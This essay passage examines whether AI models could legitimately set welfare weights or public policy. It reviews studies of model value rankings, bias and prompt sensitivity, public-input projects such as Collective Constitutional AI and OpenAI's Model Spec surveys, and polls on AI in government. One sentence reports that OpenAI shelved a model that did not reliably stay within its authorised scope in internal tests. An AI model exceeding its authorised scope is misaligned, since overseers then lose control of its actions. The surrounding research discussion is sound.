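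It is less clear what these rankings are. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of blind comparisons against work done for one it had ranked low, which is about what chance would produce. Work done after the models were simply urged to try hard won 76.8 per cent. So the rankings do not seem to motivate the models the way a person's values motivate her. That is reassuring about what a model might do on its own initiative, but much less so about making it a judge of welfare, because officials would carry out its ranking whether or not the model was motivated to act on it.

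Models other than GPT-4o also treat people unequally, and on characteristics other than nationality. In 50,400 trials, Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, the characteristics that discrimination law covers. They found significant biases in all nine, but the groups favoured varied by model and dilemma.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports the prices that five models put on an extra hour of waiting for people around the world. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 gave figures from under $1 to the maximum of $25, depending on the country. The figures from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini varied less, although the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, still valued time more highly in North America, Western Europe, Oceania, Saudi Arabia and Japan. The other three models' answers changed so much between attempts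 that the paper warns against treating their maps as firm evidence.

The test can show that those prices are unequal, but calling them biased requires a premise about what welfare is, including whose gains count and how much. An economist who measures benefits by what people would pay might expect an hour to be worth more where wages are higher. Someone who thinks an hour of a Kenyan's life matters as much as an hour of a Swiss person's will call the same prices discriminatory.

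### The same question in another setting

All these findings assume that a model has values that researchers can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that the results reflect the model rather than the design of the questionnaire, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model speak for a given culture. Khan and colleagues found that the measured values shift with the form of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral verdicts, and concluded that earlier findings on the subject did not hold.

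Their results are a reason for caution about every number in this field, including the unflattering ones. A study that asks each question in only one way may report bias that comes from the wording. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by varying the order, phrasing and language of their questions, and they still got similar rankings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) used more realistic prompts. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, while telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth condition, they asked the question without any such context.

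The order of the models' priorities stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten American lives per Japanese life into about four, or about 25. When the models compared 15 countries in another part of the study, all five leaned further towards the global South when writing a video script and further towards the North when answering the bare question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five. Even its ranking of countries by life expectancy, which is a matter of record, differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of settings.

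A government could obtain the same severity weight every time by publishing one prompt and forbidding officials to alter it. But if a different prompt would have produced a different weight, the official who wrote the prompt had a large part in setting it. That is worse than an openly political choice, because the official may not know she is making a political choice at all.

Replacing the model could have the same effect. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two well-known ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If a ministry's supplier upgraded the model, the country's definition of welfare could change without anyone in government deciding to change it.

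### How far models agree with people

The most favourable results come from asking people to rate a model's advice. Scientific American reports that Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The 900 people who rated the answers found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The researchers concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

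Ratings like these show that readers liked the advice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that people should be cautious about such studies because the column's questions are so difficult. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* responds to a similar study, which compared moral reasoning by ChatGPT-4 and university students, and attributes the model's advantage to its style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that trust also depends on whether people know who or what wrote the advice. Readers who see one answer at a time can't notice that a reworded question would have produced the opposite answer. Cheung and colleagues found this fault in models including GPT-4o, so the same model can impress 900 readers and fail a test of consistency. The comparison with Appiah is evidence only about GPT-4o,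 because the 2026 studies of newer models measure other things.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts instead of ratings and included a much newer model. They reused an experiment in which 150 people imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. In one example, a pirate has to say whether her share is acceptable when it is worth $73 to her out of a total of $236, which is more than a quarter. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions as the participants, in the same order. GPT-5.6-Terra matched the person it was paired with 61 per cent of the time. Phi-4, a far smaller and older model, matched most often, at 67 per cent. Agreement was highest when the share was very large or very small, which is also where people agree most with one another.

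No model could have scored 100 per cent, because the participants disagreed. If three people accept a share and a fourth rejects it, a model that gives one answer can match at most three of them. When Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer. A welfare judge trained this way would look more representative, even though it would give the minority's answer less often.

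The models were also consistently stricter than people about fairness, and much more inclined to call a division fair only if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Yet they almost never accepted a swap of shares that helped another pirate but left them worse off, though some people did. Cheung and colleagues had found older models more altruistic than people, so whether models are generous depends on the situation.

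Dividing pirates' treasure is very different from setting a health budget, and the 150 participants had no special knowledge of fair division. A better test would compare a model's judgments with those of patients, doctors and taxpayers who had spent weeks on a real choice. Research of that kind has barely begun. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how four families of models allocate social budgets in Spain and Germany, notes that earlier studies had looked at public budgets only indirectly.

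### Passing a test and holding a mandate

GPT-5.6-Terra is the newest model in these experiments, none of which included GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may score better, and some of the faults may disappear, as Delphi's trouble with capital letters did. But a supplier's claim that its latest model has overcome these faults is a prediction until somebody runs the tests on that model.

A failed test can be enough to rule a model out. If the weight a model gives a patient's life changes with her nationality, or with whether the prompt mentions a school essay, a ministry has enough reason not to let it set the severity weight, even without a theory of legitimacy. The same is true of a model that exceeds its instructions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did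 not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Good test results can support giving a model a clearly limited task. For example, officials could compare its forecasts of patient survival with actual outcomes, and keep using it as long as it did better than their present method. They could also have it search a draft policy for contradictions, since people can check each one it finds. Whoever is responsible for the service would still have to decide how many errors are too many, which is an ordinary part of that job.

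Designing a test of how a model defines welfare means taking sides. To check that a model ignores irrelevant features, the tester needs a list of them. Almost everyone would put skin colour on it. Age is harder, because some people think a year of life should count the same for a child and a ninety-year-old, and others think the child should come first. A tester who marks a model down for favouring the child has already settled part of the question the model was supposed to answer.

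Suppose that two models pass every test. Both give consistent answers that don't change with the wording of the question, both treat nationalities fairly, and equal numbers of well-informed people agree with each. One sets the severity weight at 1.2 and the other at 1.7. No further test of this kind could show which of them the health service should follow. A perfect score also wouldn't give either model the right to decide, just as the best marks in a law exam don't make someone a judge until she is appointed.

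## Experiments that give the public a part in the procedure

Even a model that passed every test would have no connection with the people whose welfare it judged. In some experiments, researchers have tried to create that connection by having members of the public write opinions for a model to summarise, vote on principles for training it, or choose between schemes for sharing money. How much these people decided depends on who set the question, who chose the participants, what rule combined their answers and who made the final edit.

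### Statements that a group can endorse

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study of an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who based legitimacy on discussion among the people affected. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question that the researchers had chosen. The machine drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the leading draft, and the machine revised it.

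*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that the machine contains two language models, one that writes the drafts and a reward model that predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. A voting rule that compares drafts two at a time then combines the predicted rankings. Most drafts are therefore rejected based on the reward model's predictions, without members voting on them.

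Just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators. That is a modest lead, and newer models might do better. But the figure measures which of two texts people liked more, and nobody was subject to a decision based on either.

Endorsing a statement also commits people to less than it seems. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the machine's aim as "common ground", meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation but may not deeply believe. Such a statement could leave the severity weight undecided, as could a definition of welfare limited to what everyone accepts. The same paper suggests that a mediator could instead report what a group agrees and disagrees on, as an agenda for its next discussion. That would be more useful to a committee that has to pick a number.

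The scholar Volpe has since argued that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas never said that discussion should be organised to produce consensus (summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*). *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine only looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and does not inform them itself. If everyone in a group misunderstood what a QALY was, the machine could produce a clear statement that repeated the mistake and had the group's support.

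In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) looked for several statements instead of one. They surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy and had a language model turn the replies into five statements, each meant to express a whole point of view. Each statement has to represent 20 people. The program looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to them, and repeats the search with the remaining people.

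Fish and colleagues proved that this method gives a guarantee if the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. If 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at least 6 out of 7, at least one of them must have an assigned statement that she also rates 6 or higher. The same holds for every other score, so the process cannot completely ignore a united group of that size, though a group of 19 has no such protection. Real models make errors, so Fish and colleagues tested the predictions separately and found them accurate.

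They then recruited 100 new people and matched 20 to each of the five statements. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is better evidence than approval from the original participants would have been, because the new people had not supplied the opinions the statements were based on. But describing people's views well does not settle what the law on abortion should be. Boehmer and Procaccia have since worked with Fish on a successor, PROSE, which they present in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025).

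### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, went further and trained a model on what the public told them (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded anyone who had not heard of generative AI. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey firm's tools did not track it.

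Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Each person had to vote on about 30 statements before adding one. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, abuse, nonsense and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no means of doing so.

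To choose among the 275, the researchers used software to sort the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and gave each statement a score:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.72, while one supported by 86 per cent of each scores about 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would get in, even if the group that gave 90 per cent support were so large that the first statement had more supporters overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The formula softens that rule by protecting a large bloc that votes differently from the rest, but it does little for a small minority within one of the two groups.

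The researchers, not the public, set the cut-off. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until the public's version also had 95. They did this partly to make the two lists comparable and partly to avoid trouble in training. Then they merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

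About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions, including disability, of a standard test.

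It was also slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion, as the principles about impartiality would suggest. So following the public's rules can make a model reflect the public's opinions less closely.

It is uncertain whether the model followed those rules, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow a given principle. For anyone who wants a definition of welfare, a more serious gap is that participants voted on each principle separately. Huang and colleagues did not ask what should happen when two principles conflicted, and left that to the model. The model would therefore make choices such as the severity weight, as an AI system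 would under the broad goals that Sætra would let voters set.

The experiment used a model from 2023 and had a small effect on Anthropic's own rules. In 2024 Anthropic said the research had led it to add a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document, written mainly by its own staff. The new document describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

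### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and about a third living in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed each participant between 5 and 20 of them, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

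OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranker about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the result depends on how one model applied the document, and that a different model might apply it differently. The ranker was also trained on earlier human preference data, which could have brought its rankings closer to people's.

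Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports the outcome of three proposals. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting on a huge scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that decision.

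There is a good case for the refusal. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about the effects of a million tailored messages before an election, and OpenAI says its survey did not ask people to consider such effects. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, who might have changed their minds after hearing the reason for the refusal. The participants supplied evidence about what people want, and the company decided what to do with it. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations because people may find a process with so many automated parts hard to follow.

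The survey is only one source of changes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, that dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and that a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. It also says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024. OpenAI had warned that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher the rule stands in the document's hierarchy, so the public has least influence over the rules that users cannot override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 covered teenagers' relationships with chatbots, questions based on false premises, and openness about what a model can and cannot do. The notes do not credit any of these changes to a public exercise.

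OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit humanity, but its Model Spec says the company does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding morality for everyone. It adds that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. A government that gave such a model the final say over the general welfare would therefore be giving it a role that OpenAI says it should not have.

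### Voting on a scheme after trying it

Unlike the surveys and discussions, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) had participants live with the result, in a game played for real money. In the most unequal version, one of four players received 10 coins each round and the others received 2 each. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared out.

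Suppose the rich player puts in 5 coins and the others put in both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar ideas of fairness divide it very differently:

| Scheme | Rich player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

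Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to behave and vote like earlier human players. An AI system then adjusted its own scheme to win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. The resulting scheme resembled the third one, except that players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back.

Next, 2,508 new players played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under one of the three rivals, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's scheme won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the second scheme and 54.5 per cent against the third. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4 per cent against the third scheme, too close to half to show a real preference. Koster and colleagues also spent about an hour training 61 former players to share out the money and paid them for each vote they won.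 When 244 new players compared these human referees with the AI, 63.3 per cent chose the AI.

These voters had tried both schemes, so they knew what they were choosing. Their votes also affected which scheme governed the last four rounds. If three of the four players chose a scheme, it had a 75 per cent chance of being used. The procedure was therefore a lottery weighted by votes, not quite the majority election the paper describes.

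Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. Another of their experiments shows that the minority in their game, the only rich player, was protected by being able to withhold coins. They trained a second scheme on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and in unequal games it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone had less to share, and 57.2 per cent of voters across all versions of the game preferred the original scheme. Patients with a rare and expensive disease usually have nothing to withhold, so a scheme designed to win votes might treat them much worse.

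The stakes were at most £8 a person. Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government", and present their method as a way to design policies for elected officials to consider.

### Helping people accept a loss

Most rules for dividing a health budget will disappoint somebody, so it matters whether the losers accept the result. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase it. A politically balanced group of 181 Americans from a recruitment website voted on a $30 minimum wage, on using race and gender in hiring, and on giving priority to domestic applicants.

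The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group began by talking to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. The second group, after voting, saw a display that arranged other people by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal, and heard recordings of those people describing their experiences. The third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them and answered questions about it.

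The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not had the interview. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the display would trust the decision more than about three-quarters of those who did not. Understanding of how the decision came about rose by 0.77 standard deviations, and willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though that effect was less certain. People who saw the display did not change their minds about the policies.

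The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on most other measures. It also reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving an effect of only about 0.18 for people who had both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, asking people to give more time and tell their stories could make a defeat harder to accept.

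The decisions in this study were simulated. To match each person's defeat, the researchers picked sets of profiles in which most people appeared to disagree with that person. Supporters of the minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters. This was a sensible way to study losing, but the display increased trust in a majority that the researchers had constructed. A ministry could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision that most people opposed. The experiment is good evidence about perceived legitimacy, and it also shows that perceived legitimacy can grow without any change in who decided.

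Some participants felt that majority support was not enough. One objected that being told most people supported a policy is "not a reason". In follow-up interviews, participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions but not to make the final decision.

### Who made the choices

The public's part looks smaller when the other choices are set beside it:

| Project | Question | Participants | Rule for combining answers | Final result |
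|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Researchers | Researchers recruited them in Britain | Voting rule applied to predicted rankings | Model wrote it, after participants' criticisms |
| Fish and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers recruited two US samples | One statement for each bloc of equal size | Model wrote it |
| Huang and colleagues | Researchers, with statements added by participants | Researchers, through a survey firm | Agreement in one group times agreement in the other | Researchers merged and reworded it |
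| OpenAI | Company chose the prompts | Company recruited them in 19 countries | Comparison with a model's reading of the rules | Company's reviewers approved it |
| Koster and colleagues | Researchers designed the game | Researchers, through two websites | Votes set each scheme's chance of use | AI designed it |
| Fulay and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers, through a website | None, since everyone had to lose | Researchers fixed it beforehand |

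Critics argue that exercises like these hide value choices. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the target a system optimises, its training data and its method of combining answers all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that every explicit rule for combining opinions imposes some account of representation. The Habermas Machine is designed to find what everyone can accept, while Fish and colleagues' program is designed to find what each fifth of the population thinks. Given the same opinions on severity, the first might report a consensus and the second a dispute.

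Koster and colleagues chose winning votes as the objective for every field. They write that their approach relieves AI researchers of the burden of choosing an objective for each field, but a researcher who thought the worst-off player should come first would have trained a different system.

Defenders can rightly reply that every human consultation does the same. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its question, its members and the experts who address it, and somebody drafts the report. Some of these experiments are also more transparent than an ordinary assembly. Huang and colleagues published the votes, their code and a list of the judgments they had made, so anyone who thinks the cut-off should have been 0.8 can work out which principles would have dropped out. The effect of a public meeting's chair can't be checked in this way, because nobody can rerun the meeting with a different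 one.

The reply works less well for choices made inside a model. A member of an assembly can ask the person who drafted the report why it leaves out her point. If she asks a language model the same question, Revel and Pénigaud warned, it may give a reason that is plausible but not the real one. Publishing the method does not reveal the real reason.

It also matters who is accountable for the choices. When the UK government overrode most of the replies to its consultation on NICE, the ministers responsible still had to answer to Parliament and, eventually, the voters. People who dislike OpenAI's decision on political content cannot vote out its reviewers. They can switch to another company's model, but patients who dislike a severity weight have no similar option.

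### People who did not take part

These designs can show that a group agrees on a statement, that people are satisfied with a result, or that a set of opinions is typical of a population, but not that the result binds people who took no part. The 1,002 Americans resembled other Americans in age, gender, income and region, but resembling people does not give anyone permission to decide for them. If a woman of your age and income from your town signed the same mortgage you would have chosen, you would not be bound by it.

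Larger samples would make the results more typical without changing this. They are also hard to get because, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, a machine can combine thousands of opinions but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them, which would save people's time but remove the participation that was supposed to connect the machine with the public.

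Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests moving "from public input toward public oversight", perhaps through a People's Constitutional AI Council. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, argues that the public should define values and priorities while experts carry them out. He supports this with the example of Taiwan, where trust in government reportedly rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 as officials introduced new ways to consult people. Much else changed in Taiwan in those years, so consultation may explain only part of the rise.

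A council that could reject a company's rules would have a power that no participant had in the surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI, but somebody would have to give it that power. If a company created the council, the company could also abolish it. Lazar makes a similar complaint about Facebook's Oversight Board. A council created by a parliament through law could speak for people who had never met its members, because those people could vote in parliamentary elections.

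## Surveys of what people accept as legitimate

A parliament that gave authority to a council or an AI system would want to know whether people would accept the decisions that body made. Pollsters ask people what they think of AI in politics. In survey experiments, researchers describe a decision, randomly vary who is said to have made it, and compare the ratings to see whether the decision-maker affects them. Both methods measure only perceived legitimacy.

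### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The best-known poll, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, came out in May of that year, before most people had used a chatbot. It asked people how they would feel about having fewer members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In the nine European countries surveyed, 51 per cent were in favour. Approval was 75 per cent in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. NBC Washington put the sample at 2,769 people in 11 countries. If the researchers divided it evenly, they had about 250 people per country, and chance alone could move one country's figure by six points.

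The question combines several proposals, so someone could say yes because they wanted fewer politicians or because they liked the promise about their interests. The promise also assumes that the machine already knows what is good for you, and it leaves out everyone else. A member of parliament has to weigh your interests against other people's, which is the hard part of defining the general welfare.

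An earlier poll suggests the wording mattered. In 2019, only a quarter of Europeans wanted AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The two polls covered different sets of countries, but opinion is unlikely to have moved by 26 points in two years. Even in 2021, only 30 per cent of Europeans said they would rather have an AI than a human decide on their welfare payments.

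### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, runs a recurring international survey called the Global Dialogues. In its ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries said how they would most like their community's decisions to be made. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 per cent wanted a human to. About half (49.7 per cent) wanted to make the decision themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

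In the same round, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Even if everyone who chose to put an AI in charge was in this group, about nine in ten of the group did not make that choice. Most people in the survey seem to share Estlund's view that being an expert does not make someone the boss. When asked to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

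The project says this is not a nationally representative poll. It recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. National surveys can find much less support. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites a representative German survey from 2023 in which only about 15 per cent favoured using AI in political decisions.

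### Who divides the European budget

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested how people would react to a particular decision, which polls like these cannot show. In April 2019, they gave 572 people in Germany a short text about the European Union's annual budget, with a chart of how much went to each policy area. In one version politicians had decided the budget, in another an AI system had decided it alone, and in a third the AI had made proposals that politicians then passed. Each person read one randomly assigned version, and the chart was the same in all three.

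Participants then rated the decision from 1 to 5. The ratings for input legitimacy covered whether people like them could voice their opinions and influence the decision, and those for throughput legitimacy covered whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Starke and Lünich divided output legitimacy into two parts: whether the process would achieve the EU's stated goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether people accepted the decision and agreed with it.

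| Average rating | Politicians alone | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide | Effect size, politicians v AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Throughput | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 | 0.15 |
| Output: reaching goals | 3.37 | 3.15 | 3.29 | 0.11 |
| Output: accepting the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 | 0.15 |

The effect size runs from 0, for no difference, to 1. An effect of 0.25 means the choice between politicians and AI accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings, and an effect of 0.15 means about 2 per cent. The AI scored lower than the politicians on every measure, but by half a point at most. One might expect a stronger rejection from Abiri's argument that a machine stands outside the community. The politicians' score for input was also very low, so participants did not think they had much influence to lose.

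Adding politicians to the AI removed most of the difference. The joint arrangement scored significantly lower than politicians alone only on input. Starke and Lünich had expected people to rate the AI's results above the politicians', but people rated them lower, even though the budget was identical. People's ratings of results therefore depended partly on who had produced them, so a government's ratings could fail to reflect whether its policies had improved.

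Dividing a budget between farming, research and the environment involves deciding what matters most, so this experiment comes close to the question of who should define welfare. But participants read only that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results, with no explanation of what would make a budget optimal. They may have imagined an AI choosing the EU's goals, or one working towards goals that politicians had set. The sample was also unusual, since participants were volunteers from an online panel and 59 per cent had a university-level education.

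### Where to put wind turbines

Lünich and colleagues applied similar measures to a more practical problem, choosing sites for wind turbines in Germany. Their 1,205 participants matched the population in age, gender and education. In one version a citizens' council preselected the sites, and in the other an AI system proposed them, using data that included local people's acceptance of wind power. A regional authority gave the final approval in both.

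On the same five-point scale, the council scored 0.23 points higher on input. On throughput the estimated difference was 0.01 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11), so any real difference is probably too small to matter. The two versions did not differ detectably on either measure of output. Half of the participants also read a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the warning did not make them more favourable to the AI.

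The difference in input may have little to do with AI. German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils, so the human version gave people more of a say than they usually have. Lünich and colleagues think the gap might have been smaller if they had compared the AI with an ordinary planning office. They did not test a version in which the AI decided alone. They collected their data in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the study shows what Germans thought before chatbots became familiar.

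### Getting the result one wants

People gave the procedure a throughput rating about half a point higher for each extra point of support for wind power on a five-point scale. The choice between the council and the AI made almost no difference. People may have called the procedure fair because they liked its likely outcome, but the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else could explain the link. Lünich and colleagues cite research showing a similar pattern with courts, where people who disapprove of a ruling also think less of the court or judge that gave it.

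*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which Engel and his colleagues directly tested why people want a say. Participants, mostly students, earned money by doing a tedious job and then owed 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax went to one of ten organisations, chosen by lot unless participants paid to switch to a system in which they voted. The more influence the vote gave them, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

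That seems to support theories that value participation for its own sake, and participants paid to avoid something much like Estlund's coin toss. But most of them believed, correctly, that the others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they wanted. If so, some people might give up their say to a machine they trusted to produce the same result, though the experiment involved no AI and did not test this.

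Lünich and colleagues report a study by Waldman and Martin in which human errors reduced perceived legitimacy more than algorithmic errors did. They also cite evidence that people are less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a bad decision. Both findings can be true, because people may forgive a machine for one mistake and still not want to rely on it again.

### Explanations, vetoes and appeals

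Neither German experiment varied how well anyone explained the decision. The closest evidence is the losers' consent study, where hearing other people describe their experiences increased listeners' trust in a decision that had gone against them. Engel adds that transparency can reduce trust, because it makes occasional mistakes widely known. An honest government might therefore get lower ratings than a secretive one with the same record.

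Starke and Lünich suggest that people accepted the joint arrangement because politicians could change or overrule the AI's proposals. This is plausible, but they did not test that power separately. The AI in their experiment only proposed a budget, which took effect when politicians passed it. They did not include a version in which the AI's budget would take effect unless somebody vetoed it in time. We also can't infer from their ratings how people would feel about politicians who approved every proposal without reading it.

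A right of appeal is popular in principle. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports strong preferences for explanation and recourse in its surveys. But neither German experiment varied whether participants could appeal, so they can't show how much the right would raise the ratings.

### Technical choices and choices about values

People might be more willing to let a machine carry out a goal than choose one, which is the division Debelle and Fischer recommended for central banks. Some answers in the Global Dialogues fit this. A third of respondents would choose an AI that applied existing rules and reached an answer quickly over a longer meeting in person, but only 13.5 per cent would let common ground identified by an AI become the basis for new policies or rules.

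Other answers do not fit the central-bank principle. More people said that AI should never set a criminal sentence (70.6 per cent) than said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. A sentencing judge mostly applies rules that others have made, so under the principle AI should be more acceptable in that role. The Collective Intelligence Project's explanation is that people want less AI when more is at stake. If so, respondents see more at stake in one person's liberty than in the rules for a whole society, perhaps because a prison sentence is easier to imagine.

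The AI's role in a decision also seems to matter more than the subject of the decision. When people chose between help from an AI and help from a human, 47.8 per cent wanted the AI's help with decisions on spending local taxes, and 28.0 per cent wanted a human's. For everyday administrative decisions, the figures were 45.4 and 27.2 per cent. Spending taxes involves more disagreement about values, but people wanted an AI adviser for it about as often. They were far more reluctant to let the AI decide. A better test would give people the same health budget and vary only whether the AI forecast survival or set the severity weight.

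### Obedience and the right to decide

Acceptance has practical value whether or not it makes a government legitimate. A government that people consider legitimate needs fewer inspectors and police, and Engel's participants paid their tax more honestly when they had more influence over it. Surveys can help a ministry avoid a system that doctors would ignore and patients would challenge in court. They can also test factual claims philosophers rely on, such as Sætra's claim that people will accept government by machine if they take part in the debate about its values.

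On Beetham's view, an algorithm with seats in parliament might have a better claim to legitimacy in China, where three-quarters of those polled liked the idea, than in Britain, where most did not. But his test depends on people's beliefs about what justifies power, and a yes-or-no answer to one poll question doesn't reveal those beliefs. On a purely moral view, the difference in opinion between the two countries would not matter, because a majority can accept a ruler who persecutes a minority, and voters can detest a properly elected government for raising a necessary tax.

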